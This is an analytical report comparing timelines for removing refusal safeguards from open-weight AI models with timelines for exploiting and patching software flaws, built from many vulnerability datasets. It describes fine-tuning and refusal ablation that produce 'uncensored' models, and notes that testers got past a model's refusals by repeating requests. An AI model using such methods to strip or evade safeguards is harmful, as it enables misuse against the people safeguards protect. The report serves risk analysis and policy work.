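# How quickly safeguards on released AI model weights are removed, compared with how quickly software flaws are exploited and patched

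## What the two timelines measure

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, run and modify. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. Developers usually train such a model to refuse harmful requests before they publish it, but people who download it can undo that training, and the developer cannot recall the file. Whether and how to publish weights depends partly on how quickly people undo the training and how soon someone then uses the altered copy to cause harm.

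The record for software flaws is much longer than the one for AI safeguards. Since about 2000, researchers have modelled and measured how soon attackers exploit a newly public flaw and how soon users install the patch. Comparing the two records makes sense only if the events in them correspond. It also requires care with the published numbers, because organisations that report a "time to exploit" measure it between different events.

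### Open weights and the safeguards on them

A closed model stays on computers that its developer controls, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 is closed; GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two Chinese models from 2026, are open-weight. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of release options. Some developers, for example, let customers adjust a closed model through an interface, but the adjusted copy stays where the developer can inspect or delete it. The most open releases include the training data and code as well as the weights. Most models called "open source" are only open-weight.

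The download is the step that matters for timing. GitHub and Hugging Face, the sites where developers share code and models, can take a copy down, and Bengio and colleagues think this deters many casual users. Removing a copy doesn't stop someone who already has the file or finds it re-uploaded elsewhere.

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from helping with harm. Some safeguards sit outside the model. A filter, often a second, smaller model, checks requests and answers and blocks the harmful ones. Staff monitor traffic for suspicious patterns, and the developer bans accounts. These safeguards require users to reach the model through the developer. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that developers cannot apply such measures universally once the weights are public. Someone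 who runs the weights on a private machine never encounters these safeguards, so the removal time is zero.

In refusal training, the developer shows the model many harmful requests together with suitable refusals, and adjusts the weights until the model declines such requests on its own. The tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights as everything else the model can do, so it is released with them, and anyone who has the file can change them.

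People remove safeguards from released weights in two main ways. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a small set of examples, which can shift the weights until the model complies with requests it used to refuse. In refusal ablation, someone edits the weights directly, without further training, to suppress the internal signal that leads the model to refuse. Both methods produce a stripped model, which users also call "uncensored" or "abliterated". Redistribution is when another person repackages and reposts a stripped model.

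Stripping removes a model's refusals without adding knowledge the model lacked, though fine-tuning on specialist material can also add knowledge. Some misuse of open-weight models doesn't depend on stripping, so it can begin before the first stripped copy appears. When AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking tasks, the unaltered model refused only occasionally, and the testers got past those refusals by repeating the request a few times.

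### The life of a software flaw

CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, describes the usual order of events. After somebody discovers a flaw, the vendor (the company or project that makes the program) receives a report, checks it and develops a remedy, ideally a patch that corrects the code. The public then learns of the flaw and the remedy, and the people who run the program install the patch. These steps sometimes happen out of order or more than once.

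Disclosure is when the flaw becomes public. Discoverers used to either deal privately with the vendor or publish at once, sometimes without telling the vendor. The normal practice today, according to *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), is coordinated disclosure, in which the discoverer goes to an intermediary who works with the vendor, and the vendor gets a fixed period to prepare a patch before the details come out. So the patch usually exists by the time outsiders hear of the flaw. In *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024), the fix preceded disclosure for 268 of 312 flaws. The gap is often short. In one case from that paper, the fixed version of Apache James, a mail server, went into a software repository on 19 October 2017, the project announced it late that evening, and the release on GitHub followed early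 the next morning.

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw, and an attack is the use of that code on someone's system without permission. Researchers often write exploits, called proofs of concept, only to show that a flaw is real. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) distinguishes between exploits and attacks. Its *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* counts an attacker's failed attempt on a decoy machine as exploitation, but not scanning for vulnerable systems, research or a published proof of concept.

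Distinguishing attacks from the publication of exploit code changes the statistics a great deal. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) of Luxembourg's computer incident centre computed timelines for several thousand flaws. They found that 40% of the attack dates in their first run were actually the dates when someone published exploit code, which one data collector had filed under the wrong type. After the correction, the number of flaws that attackers had apparently used before disclosure fell from 458 to 86.

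A CVE is a public identifier, such as CVE-2019-0863, that an authorised body (often the vendor) assigns to a known flaw. A known exploited vulnerability, or KEV, is a flaw that appears on a list because attackers have used it. CISA maintains one such list and adds a flaw only if it has a CVE, reliable evidence of attacks and a clear remedy. Under the directive that CISA (2026) issued in June, KEV status is one factor in how quickly US federal agencies must patch a flaw. The security firm VulnCheck maintains a longer list. It added 884 flaws in 2025, while CISA added 245.

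A zero-day is a flaw that attackers use before its disclosure or patch, and an n-day is one that they first use afterwards. Organizations disagree about which event to measure from. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, uses the patch, so a publicly known flaw that is attacked before it is fixed still counts as a zero-day. VulnCheck uses the CVE identifier, but its researcher Patrick Garrity warned in Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* that the CVE can be late. Some flaws appear in a public advisory and are attacked before they receive an identifier, so VulnCheck records the attack as coming first even though defenders had already been warned.

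### The events side by side

The two histories line up roughly like this.

| Open-weight model | Software flaw | Intervals to compare |
|---|---|---|
| The developer publishes the weights | Someone discloses the flaw | Both clocks start here |
| Someone posts the first stripped copy | Someone publishes the first working exploit | Release to stripped copy; disclosure to public exploit |
| First documented misuse | First attack | Release to misuse; disclosure to attack |
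| The developer releases an improved later model (**doubtful match**) | The vendor releases a patch | Release to later model; disclosure to patch |

The last row is doubtful because a patch replaces the faulty code on each machine that installs it, but releasing a better model does not change existing copies of the old one. The table has no row for installing the patch because no event on the model side corresponds to it.

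### When the software clocks start and stop

The interval from disclosure to public exploit runs from the first public document that describes the flaw to the first publication of exploit code for it. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy can only date the first publication in their own sources, so they miss any earlier exploit posted elsewhere. They also do not check that the code works. Their figure therefore only approximates the time to the first working exploit, and it could be too long or too short.

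Time to exploit is harder to define. It generally means the interval from a flaw's disclosure or patch to its first known use in an attack, and it is negative if the attack came first. Mandiant measures from the patch, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* (2024). Garrity's *State of Exploitation 2026* measures from the publication of the CVE, as a proxy for when defenders hear of the flaw, to the first evidence of an attack. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* also starts at publication but stops when CISA adds the flaw to its list, so its endpoint is an agency's decision rather than an attack. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy start "time to exploit" at the earliest recorded date on which anyone discovered, reported or disclosed the flaw, and report the interval from disclosure separately.

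The time to exploitation can be positive or negative, depending on whether it is measured from a flaw's disclosure or from its patch. Google Cloud gives the example of CVE-2019-0863, a Microsoft Windows flaw that became public in December 2018 and had no patch until May 2019. If the first attack had come in March, it would have been about three months after disclosure and about two months before the patch. The flaw would then be an n-day by the first measure and a zero-day by the second.

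This partly explains why reports on 2025 can give a mean of minus seven days (Kutscher, in *M-Trends 2026*), a median of five days (Rapid7) and a median of 120 days (Garrity, in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*) without contradicting one another. The reports also cover different sets of flaws, and the first figure is a mean while the other two are medians.

The end of the interval is also hard to date. For most flaws, nobody publishes the date of the first attack, so analysts use the date when a list of exploited flaws added the flaw. They did so for 2,401 of the 3,756 attack dates that Bonhomme and Dulaunoy examined. CISA's list opened in November 2021 with 287 flaws, and attackers plainly did not start exploiting all of them that day. An accurate listing date shows only that attacks had begun by then. Many records also give a day without an hour, so when an attack and a patch share a date,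 nobody can tell which came first. This hardly matters for intervals of months, but it matters a lot for intervals of a day or two.

A further interval runs from the patch's release to its installation. It ends at a different time for each organisation, and organisations seldom publish the date, so Bonhomme and Dulaunoy leave it out. A patch adoption curve, drawn from data on many systems, plots the share of affected systems that have installed the fix against time. If A(t) is the chance that an attack is available by time t, and P(t) is the share of systems with the patch, exposure is A(t) × (1 − P(t)). Exposure is therefore lower when systems are patched sooner or attacks take longer to develop. If there is a 50% chance that an attack is available and 40% of systems are still unpatched, exposure is 0.2.

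### When the model clocks start and stop

For models, the timeline starts when outsiders can download the weights, which can be later than the model's announcement. When AISI published its analysis in mid-2026, the weights of Kimi K3 had not yet been released but were scheduled for release at the end of July. A theft or leak would also start the timeline, without any announcement, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025.

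The first interval ends when someone publicly posts a copy of the model with its safeguards removed. People who remove them for their own use leave no such record, so the safeguards may have been removed well before the posting date. A listing in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog has the same weakness, because exploitation may have begun well before the listing.

Laboratory experiments measure the working time or computing time needed to strip a model's safeguards, from the start of the alteration until the model complies with test requests. This can be much shorter than the calendar time between release and removal. A model might take two hours to strip, but a month might pass before anyone tries. Working time indicates how easy the safeguards are to remove, while calendar time also depends on how many people want to remove them.

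The interval from release to misuse ends at the earliest documented harmful use or attempted use. It should end on the date of the act, but often only the date of the report is public. The report comes later because someone must first notice the harm, work out that a model was involved and identify which one. A long interval may therefore reflect slow misuse or slow detection, and the dates alone are not enough to tell which.

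### Time for whom, and for what

In software, the time before disclosure lets the vendor write a patch, and the time between the patch and the first attack lets users install it. CERT/CC's *On the Desirability of Possible Histories* therefore judges cases by the order of events. It considers a case very good if users have deployed the fix before an exploit becomes public or attacks occur, and quite bad if attacks begin before the vendor knows of the flaw.

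The developer of an open-weight model has most of its useful time before it releases the weights. It can use a staged release, which gives access in steps, for example to selected users first, then through a hosted service, and then by publishing the weights. If only selected defenders have access at first, such as maintainers of widely used software, that period is a defender-first window.

Capability lag may also give defenders time that no developer of open weights planned. It is the time between a closed model's release and the release of an open-weight model with similar test results. AISI describes it as preparation time for those who defend computer systems, and put it at four to seven months for hacking skills in mid-2026. The lag does not include the time needed to remove the open-weight model's safeguards, which would give defenders more time.

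Whether any of these periods is long enough depends on the work that must be done in it. A month may be plenty of time to write a patch but far too little to install it on every hospital's machines. For each interval in the record, it therefore matters both how long a developer or defender has and what they need to do in that time.

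## How soon software flaws are exploited

Attackers exploit some software flaws before they are published and others within days of publication. About 98 or 99 in every hundred flaws have no known attack. Published figures for "time to exploit" cover only the flaws that have been attacked, and they range from minus seven days to most of a year.

### From patch to attack

Mandiant averages the time between a flaw's patch and the first attack it knows of. SoS-VO's *Time-To-Exploit*, a summary on a website for security researchers, gives an average of 63 days for 2018–19 and 44 days for 2020 to early 2021. The average then fell to 32 days for 2021–22 and five days for 2023. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports an average of minus one day for 2024 and an estimated minus seven days for 2025, meaning that on average the first known attack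 came before the patch.

The 2023 figure is based on 138 flaws, of which attackers exploited 97 as zero-days and 41 as n-days. It is unclear whether Mandiant counted zero-days the same way in every period. SoS-VO says the 2021–22 figure measures time before or after public disclosure, while Help Net Security says the 2023 figure measures time before or after the patch. If the earlier averages left out some attacks that preceded the patch, part of the decline comes from a change in counting method.

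Zero-days also made up 70% of the 2023 sample, up from an earlier share of 62% reported by Breaker Rolfe (2024) in *Google Mandiant*. Zero-days have negative intervals and n-days have positive ones, so a larger share of zero-days lowers the mean even if no attacker gets faster. This probably explains only some of the fall. An eight-point shift lowers the mean by 8% of the gap between the average n-day and zero-day intervals, so that gap would have to be about 340 days for the shift alone to take the mean from 32 days to five.

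Attackers seem to have become faster with n-days. CPO Magazine reported that they exploited 12% of the 2023 n-days within a day, 29% within a week and 56% within a month. There were only 41 n-days, so these percentages represent 5, 12 and 23 flaws. Two took longer than six months, compared with at least a quarter in earlier years. Some of this change may be due to the timing of Mandiant's analysis, which it published in October 2024, too soon to include an attack that came two years after a 2023 patch.

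A patch can still be useful when the interval is negative. The three flaws that Mandiant's investigators encountered most often in 2025, in business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft, were all zero-days. At least two groups exploited the Microsoft flaw, in SharePoint, before the patch. Three more groups exploited it after Microsoft released patches in late July. Installing those patches promptly would have given an organisation some protection against these three later groups.

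### From publication to attack

VulnCheck's reports measure time from a CVE's publication and give enough detail to compare whole distributions. The table groups Garrity's counts of flaws for which evidence of attack first appeared in each period.

| Time from CVE publication to first evidence of attack | 2025 (884 flaws) | First half of 2026 (495 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 256 (29.0%) | 116 (23.4%) |
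| 1 to 31 days | 80 (9.0%) | 75 (15.2%) |
| 32 to 365 days | 228 (25.8%) | 156 (31.5%) |
| More than a year | 320 (36.2%) | 148 (29.9%) |

The median time until evidence of attacks appeared fell from 120 days to 80 because a smaller share of the flaws were more than a year old at that point. The share with such evidence by day 31 barely changed, from 38.0% to 38.6%. The lower median matters to someone with a backlog of old unpatched systems, but it has little bearing on how long people have to patch a new flaw.

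In six months of 2026, VulnCheck recorded almost as many attacks between day 1 and day 31 (the second row) as in the whole of 2025. Attackers may have become quicker to use published flaws, or CVEs may have come out earlier relative to the attacks, which would move flaws from the first row to the second without any change in what attackers did. The data are also consistent with earlier publication, since the first row shrank by nearly as many percentage points as the second grew.

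The first row depends a good deal on how people publish CVEs. VulnCheck itself published the CVEs for 81 of the 884 flaws in 2025 and 34 of the 495 in 2026. When someone issues an identifier because an attack is already known, the flaw automatically falls in the first row. So does a flaw announced in the same advisory as the attacks on it, which is common among makers of operating systems. Garrity warns that not all same-day cases are zero-days. The share of flaws exploited on or before publication was 23.6% in 2024, so 2025 may have been an unusual year.

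Rapid7 (2026) looks at a narrower group, newly disclosed flaws that score 7 or more on the ten-point CVSS severity scale. It reported that the number of these flaws with confirmed attacks rose from 71 in 2024 to 146 in 2025, while the median time from publication to CISA listing fell from 8.5 days to 5.0 and the mean fell from 61.0 days to 28.5. The mean was over five times the median in both years, which indicates that a minority of flaws reached the list much later than the rest.

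Rapid7's figure for the third quarter of 2026 is shorter still, at an average of three days from disclosure to exploitation (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). Rapid7 tracked 43 newly exploited flaws of high or critical severity that quarter, and 34 of them required neither a login nor any action by a user, so one would expect attackers to use those first. The three-day figure does not extend the annual series, because it is an average time to exploitation and the annual figures measure time to listing.

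A count by Carl Heaton of Steelwise, a technology consultancy in Sheffield, shows how much the choice of sample matters. Heaton (2026), in *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old*, also measured the time from publication to CISA listing, but for 1,656 listed flaws of any age or severity. The median was 272 days. About 13% were listed by the day of publication, and 47% took more than a year. Many of the long intervals come from old flaws, including ones that CISA added in bulk when it opened the list in 2021. Rapid7 leaves out old flaws, so very long intervals can't appear in its data.

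Rapid7's five days is therefore a reasonable guide to how soon CISA lists a serious new flaw, if CISA lists the flaw soon at all. It is a weaker guide to when the first attack happens, because VulnCheck often had evidence of attacks days, months or even years before CISA did. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck's decoys, real machines left vulnerable on purpose, recorded attacks on 61 of the newly exploited flaws. CISA had listed only 12 of those.

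### From disclosure to exploit code

Publishing exploit code is the counterpart of posting a model with its safeguards removed. The standard academic baseline for how soon exploit code appears is a 2020 study by Allen Householder and colleagues. Of the 75,807 CVEs it covered, 3,164 had public exploit code. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite its median of two days to publication and its mean of 91 days. The mean is much higher because some exploits appeared very late.

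*The Secret Life of CVEs* (Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues, 2025) describes its data as exploits from two public collections, ExploitDB and Metasploit, between 2013 and 2020. It reports that 75% of CVEs had an exploit within 28 days. That can only mean 75% of the CVEs that ever had one, because 96% of the sample had none. An older study by Stefan Frei and colleagues, of 14,000 flaws from 1996 to 2006, also found that exploits were published quickly, with 95% available within a month of disclosure.

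Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's median for the same interval is 610 days, about 300 times longer. Their sample consists of flaws with evidence of attacks, and the median excludes cases in which the exploit appeared before or together with the disclosure. Householder and colleagues started from CVEs in general, whether or not anyone had attacked them. Their two-day figure is more relevant to how soon exploit code appears after a typical disclosure, though it applies to about 4% of flaws.

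Public exploit code doesn't reliably lead to attacks. Of the flaws disclosed in 2023 that had at least one public exploit, 72% had no known attack, and Mandiant found no consistent relation between when an exploit appeared and when it was used. Help Net Security contrasts two cases. Attackers quickly used a flaw in WooCommerce Payments, a WordPress plug-in, once an exploit was available, because the attack was easy to automate. A flaw in the software that runs Fortinet's firewalls got immediate publicity and public exploits, but attackers took much longer to use it. They had to get past several memory protections and work through an unusual encoding scheme, and the likely targets had other defences.

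### Attacks before disclosure

In a 2012 study, Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş measured zero-day attacks more directly than is possible from published dates. They used records that the security company Symantec collected from 11 million computers between 2008 and 2011, and looked for files that exploited a flaw and were on a machine before the flaw was disclosed.

They found 18 such flaws. The attacks had run for between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure, with an average of 312 days. The sample is small and excludes zero-days still undisclosed at the time of the study. Still, the result shows how long an attack can go unnoticed even when many computers are sending back data.

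The volume of attacks rose by up to 100,000 times after disclosure. Before disclosure, an attacker with a zero-day has reason to choose a few valuable targets, because wide use makes discovery more likely. Once the flaw is public, anyone can study it. Time to exploit, when measured only to the first attack, doesn't distinguish between spying on a single victim and a worldwide campaign, though the campaign is far more dangerous to an ordinary organisation. For most users, the period just after disclosure is probably much more dangerous than the year before it, even when the recorded time to exploit is negative.

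### What a mean of minus seven days can hide

Suppose that ten flaws were first attacked −120, −30, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 20 and 49 days after the patch. The mean is −7 days and the median is 1.5 days. Six of the ten attacks came after the day of the patch and only two came before it.

Attackers used one of the ten flaws 120 days early. Excluding it raises the mean by more than twelve days, to 5.6, and the median by half a day, to 2. The change in the mean is about as large as the difference between Mandiant's values for 2023 and 2025.

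This effect is smaller in larger samples, but it does not disappear. Adding one flaw attacked 312 days early to a sample of 138 would lower the mean by more than two days. The mean could also fall because investigators got better at tracing attacks back to their start, even if attackers were no faster. Help Net Security mentions improved detection as a possible reason for the rise in recorded zero-days.

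Kutscher takes the mean of minus seven days to show that exploitation routinely happens before a patch exists. That may well be true, but a mean can be negative even when most attacks come after the patch, as in the invented example. The 70% share of zero-days in 2023 is better evidence. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy avoid the problem with the mean by reporting separate medians for positive and negative intervals.

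A sample limited to new flaws makes exploitation look faster than it is. A flaw published last month can appear in the data only if attackers used it within the month, because slower attacks haven't happened yet. Garrity marks the latest groups in VulnCheck's charts as incomplete for this reason. A comparison between years is fair only if attackers have had the same amount of time to exploit each year's flaws.

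### Missing and misleading dates

Bonhomme and Dulaunoy measured how much of the timeline can be reconstructed from public, machine-readable records. For 3,758 flaws with evidence of attacks, they could date the disclosure in 98% of cases, public exploit code in 36%, a patch in 16% and the report to the vendor in none. Red Hat and Microsoft supplied nine-tenths of the patch dates, so there is little public data on the timing of attacks relative to patches for most other software.

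There are more attack dates than patch dates, but they are not much more reliable. Only 875 of the 3,756 are first-hand observations, nearly all from one network of decoy machines. More than a thousand fall on days when a catalogue, or the researchers' own database, added a backlog of entries. One catalogue had filled in missing listing dates with the time the CVE was published. If the researchers had taken those dates literally, the number of flaws apparently attacked before disclosure would have risen from 69 to 157.

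Excluding the backlog days and the pairs of dates that could not be put in order left 366 flaws with both a patch date and an attack date. The attack evidence came first for 59, or 16%. In Mandiant's 2023 sample, attacks preceded the patch for 70% of flaws. The samples differ, but late listing dates must account for some of the gap. If attackers used a flaw in March, the vendor patched it in April and a catalogue listed it in May, the flaw will appear in public records as an n-day, first exploited after the patch. Mandiant's analysts can sometimes date attacks more accurately because they investigate break-ins themselves, but their evidence is biased towards organisations that hire Mandiant and attacks serious enough to investigate.

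When evidence of an attack appeared after the flaw was disclosed, the median gap was 298 days, close to Heaton's 272. Both figures overstate the true time to exploitation by an unknown amount because the recorded attack dates are late.

### How few flaws have known attacks

All of these averages leave out flaws that nobody is known to have attacked. VulnCheck's count of newly exploited flaws equalled 1.4% of the CVEs published in the first half of 2026, down from a peak of 2.7% in the second half of 2023. The number of exploited flaws had grown by 10% over the previous six months, while the number of CVEs had grown by 45%. Many of the exploited flaws were published in earlier years, so 1.4% isn't the chance that a new flaw will be attacked. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's database has cumulative evidence of attacks for about 0.9% of 418,263 CVE records.

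The chance of an early attack is even lower. The 1.4% ratio implies about 35,000 new CVEs in the half-year. Roughly 200 of them, or about one in 180, had evidence of attack within 31 days of publication. The final count will be somewhat higher because flaws published in late June had little time to qualify. Rapid7 found a comparable rate of 0.8% for severe flaws disclosed in 2025.

These percentages vary by source. Google counted 127 exploited flaws for 2025, about a seventh of VulnCheck's total. Counting unreported attacks would raise both totals, but it is unlikely to raise the share of flaws exploited from 1% to a majority, since most flaws are in obscure products or give an attacker little of value.

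The low rate of exploitation helps defenders, because they can patch the few dangerous flaws first. It also means a short time to exploit isn't evidence that most flaws are attacked quickly. An average of three days for 43 flaws in a quarter is compatible with attackers ignoring tens of thousands of others.

### Whether AI is shortening the times

AI is unlikely to have caused most of the fall in Mandiant's mean time to exploit, which dropped from 63 days to five by 2023, when AI models were poor at writing exploits. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider even the breaches of 2025 to have been the direct result of AI, and attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to human and systemic failures.

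By 2026 AI models were much better at hacking. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and found Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the earlier trend (90% interval of three to thirteen months). Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model builds exploits. In one of them, ExploitGym, the model gets descriptions of 898 real flaws and has to use each flaw to run its own code, with standard protections switched off. This is close to what an attacker has to do between disclosure and an n-day attack. Epoch AI was less sure how much Mythos Preview had improved at finding unknown flaws, which matters more for zero-days.

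Criminals have also begun to use such abilities. The Next Web reported in May 2026 that a criminal group had used AI to build a zero-day exploit and planned to use it on a mass scale. Google's threat researchers found the exploit first and worked with the vendor. By November, Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) described attackers as shifting to autonomous attacks. Cases like these show that attackers use AI, but not how much time it saves across all attacks.

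Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) offers the best statistical support, concluding that AI is measurably changing how fast flaws are discovered and exploited. Greig's *Google* (2026) reports that Google counted 141 exploited flaws from January to August 2026, more than in all of 2025. According to Woollacott's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026), the monthly average of exploited flaws rose from 10.5 to 18, but zero-days rose only from eight to 11. The other exploited flaws, which already had a patch when they were attacked, rose from about 2.5 a month to seven.

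AI help would show up first in attacks on flaws that have already been patched. A patch reveals what the vendor changed, and a model can compare the old and new versions to work out the flaw. Google's researchers say it is "possible" that attackers find this easier than discovering new zero-days. Their main example is a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access product, which a security company's AI agent found. One group of attackers was using the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more were using it within seven. The case doesn't show whether the attackers themselves used AI.

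Using Mandiant's mean to settle the argument is also a problem because the mean depends partly on the share of exploited flaws that are zero-days. In Google's figures, that share fell from about 76% to 61%. Zero-days add negative intervals to the mean, so a smaller share of them could raise the mean for 2026 even if attackers were taking less time to exploit each published flaw.

VulnCheck's 2026 figures, however, suggest at first sight that AI has not sharply shortened the time from disclosure to attack. If it had, the number of CVEs with evidence of attacks within 31 days should have risen, especially with so many more flaws to attack. That number was about 200 for CVEs published in the first half of 2026, and Garrity gives comparable counts of 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025. Garrity also found known attacks on 14 of 1,061 flaws that AI had helped to discover, or 1.3%, about the same rate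 as for all flaws. According to *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026), the list of AI-discovered flaws came from Garrity's record of flaws from Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defenders, and from a tracking project at Berkeley.

The 1.3% figure shows that flaws found with AI are no more likely than others to attract attacks. It is often used against the claim about speed, but it doesn't test that claim, and it leaves out attackers who use AI to exploit flaws that people found. The flat count of early attacks is the stronger objection, but its data end in June 2026. Anthropic had given the April version of Mythos Preview to Glasswing participants, so few attackers could have used the strongest exploit-writing model of that period.

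Rapid7's researchers, working from later data, remain sceptical that AI is driving exploitation. AI played an operational part in 8% of the threat reports they tracked in the third quarter, and Christiaan Beek, who leads Rapid7's intelligence work, told Pogorelec that AI-driven exploitation "hasn't materialized". The 8% is probably an undercount, because an exploit written with a model's help may leave no sign of the model on the victim's machine. Even so, the figure makes it hard to argue that AI was behind most attacks that quarter.

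AI probably had little to do with the long decline up to 2025 and is probably speeding up some attacks on published flaws in 2026. Google's monthly counts and VulnCheck's 75 attacks between day 1 and day 31 are both consistent with a modest acceleration. A large acceleration should have raised VulnCheck's total for the first month, but that total had not risen by June. A better test would include only flaws that had a patch available before any attack, follow each for the same number of days, and compare the share attacked from one quarter to the next.

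## How soon software patches are installed

Organisations patch most machines within a month once a flaw is known to be under attack, but take much longer to patch the rest. In the year to October 2025, 35% of the vulnerable copies in the largest public dataset were still unpatched four weeks after CISA listed the flaw, and about 9% after a year. Software that updates itself can be patched much faster.

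### How to read a patch adoption curve

The data come from scanners, programs that check an organisation's computers for known flaws. A scanner creates one record, called an instance, for each flaw it finds on each machine, so one flaw on 400 laptops makes 400 instances. Analysts choose a starting date, such as the day CISA listed the flaw, and calculate the share of instances that organisations had fixed by the end of each later week. This share usually rises steeply at first and then levels off.

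Many analysts instead plot the share of instances still unpatched, which they call a survival curve. It gives the same information, since 35% unpatched means 65% patched. Both curves count the machines that haven't been patched, while an average time to patch leaves them out. If an organisation patches half its machines in a day and never patches the rest, its average time to patch is one day.

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) includes survival curves built from the records of Qualys, a company that sells scanning and patching products. An appendix to Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) analyses the same records at greater length. The records cover about a billion instances of flaws on CISA's list, from more than 10,000 organisations. Each year in the data runs from November to October.

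| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instances (millions) | 68.7 | 120.8 | 295.8 | 527.3 |
| Open 7 days after listing | 61.5% | 70.7% | 60.0% | 68.1% |
| Open after 28 days | 44.6% | 34.8% | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Open after 91 days | 32.4% | 19.4% | 14.6% | 20.6% |
| Open after 182 days | 25.8% | 11.7% | 9.2% | 13.4% |
| Open after 364 days | 18.0% | 7.3% | 5.1% | 9.0% |

The 2022 column is hard to compare with the others because CISA's list was new that year. Patching improved at every point on the curve from 2023 to 2024, then returned to roughly its 2023 level in 2025.

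The long tail in 2025 was also unusually flat, with the open share falling only from 9.7% to 9.0% between day 280 and day 364. Qualys concludes that organisations have in effect stopped working on the remaining 47 million instances, but that may be too strong. Qualys counts 47.3 million instances as open at day 364 and 47.1 million as open when observation ended. These figures are so close that the first probably includes every instance still open at the end, even where CISA had listed the flaw only a few months before. If so, organisations are still working on some of these instances, and the curve is flat partly because few instances were old enough to be closed that late. Qualys expects the opposite bias, with short observation making the tail look slightly better than it is. The day-28 figures are safer to compare between years, since nearly all the flaws had been on the list for that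 long.

### Forty-three days and nine days

Verizon also measured how often organisations fix a flaw on every affected machine. It combined data from several scanning firms, covering more than 13,000 organisations, and checked each organisation's progress on each listed flaw. Across 515,170 pairs of an organisation and a flaw, organisations had fully fixed 26% in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. They had done nothing about 16%, up from 12%, and had patched only some machines in the remaining 58%.

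The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43, based on 10,597 companies in 2025. However, Qualys reports a median of nine days from detection to closure, the same as in 2024.

Qualys's median of nine days is the time to fix one flaw on one machine, while Verizon's median of 43 days is the time until a company has fixed the flaw on its last affected machine. Suppose a company has ten vulnerable machines and patches them after 3, 5, 7, 8, 9, 9, 12, 20, 30 and 43 days. The median time per machine is nine days, but the company takes 43 days to patch them all.

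Both medians also make patching look faster than it is, because they leave out unfinished work. The nine-day median excludes instances that were still open when observation ended. The 43-day median covers only the roughly one-quarter of flaws that a company eventually fixed everywhere. The curve is more useful than either median for estimating how many machines an attacker could still reach.

### Why patching got worse in 2025

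Verizon and Qualys both blame the volume of flaws. The median company had 16 listed flaws to patch in 2025, up from 11 in 2024. The number of instances in Qualys's data rose by 78%, although the number of organisations changed little. Alex Pinto, lead author of Verizon's report, said telling people to patch faster "is not an argument anymore", according to IT Brew's *By the numbers*. In all four years, organisations left 60% to 70% of instances open after the first week, and Verizon suggests this may be close to a limit on how fast they can patch.

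Volume can't be the whole explanation, because patching got faster from 2023 to 2024 even though instances rose by 145%, almost twice the following year's rate. Perhaps organisations had spare capacity in 2024 and ran out in 2025, but the curves alone don't establish that.

Once organisations had found a flaw, they patched it almost as quickly as before. When Qualys counts from the scanner's first detection of the flaw, the share still open after seven days rose only from 58.3% to 60.2%. The table counts from CISA's listing, and on that measure the share rose from 60.0% to 68.1%. Organisations had patched 12.1% of instances before CISA listed the flaw, down from 16.6%, which could account for up to 4.5 points of the 8.1-point rise. Later detection may explain some of the rest.

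Writing for Qualys, Abbasi (2026) argues in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* that no incremental investment in staff, tools or process can close the gap, and recommends a "Risk Operations Center", an automated system that confirms which flaws are exploitable and then fixes them. Qualys sells the parts of such a system. Its data are good evidence that patching is slow but weak evidence for this remedy, because they don't compare organisations that use the system with organisations that don't. Others draw different advice from the same curves. Pinto favours defences that limit what an attacker can reach. Tod Beardsley of runZero (2026), a former CISA section chief whose company sells tools for mapping networks, thinks organisations must choose which listed flaws matter most to them, because they can't fix them all in time.

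All these figures stop in 2025 and, as Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) points out, predate the surge in AI-assisted research into flaws. The number of new CVEs has since grown sharply, so patching could well be slower now, unless AI is also helping organisations to install patches.

### Attackers often start first

Day 0 on the main Qualys curve is the day CISA listed the flaw, by which time attackers are already exploiting it. Some organisations have patched it by then too, and Qualys counts those patches as installed on day 0. Rapid7 found a median of five days from publication to listing, so a machine still unpatched on day 28 may have been open to attack for about five weeks or much longer.

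Qualys gives a timeline for each of 52 listed flaws. Attackers had an exploit for WinRAR, a file-compression program, 110 days before anyone disclosed the flaw. The average organisation took another 137 days to patch it, and about 15% of vulnerable systems were still unpatched a year after disclosure. The first known attack on a flaw in Oracle's WebLogic server software came 71 days after disclosure, which should have been enough time to patch it, but the average organisation took 242 days.

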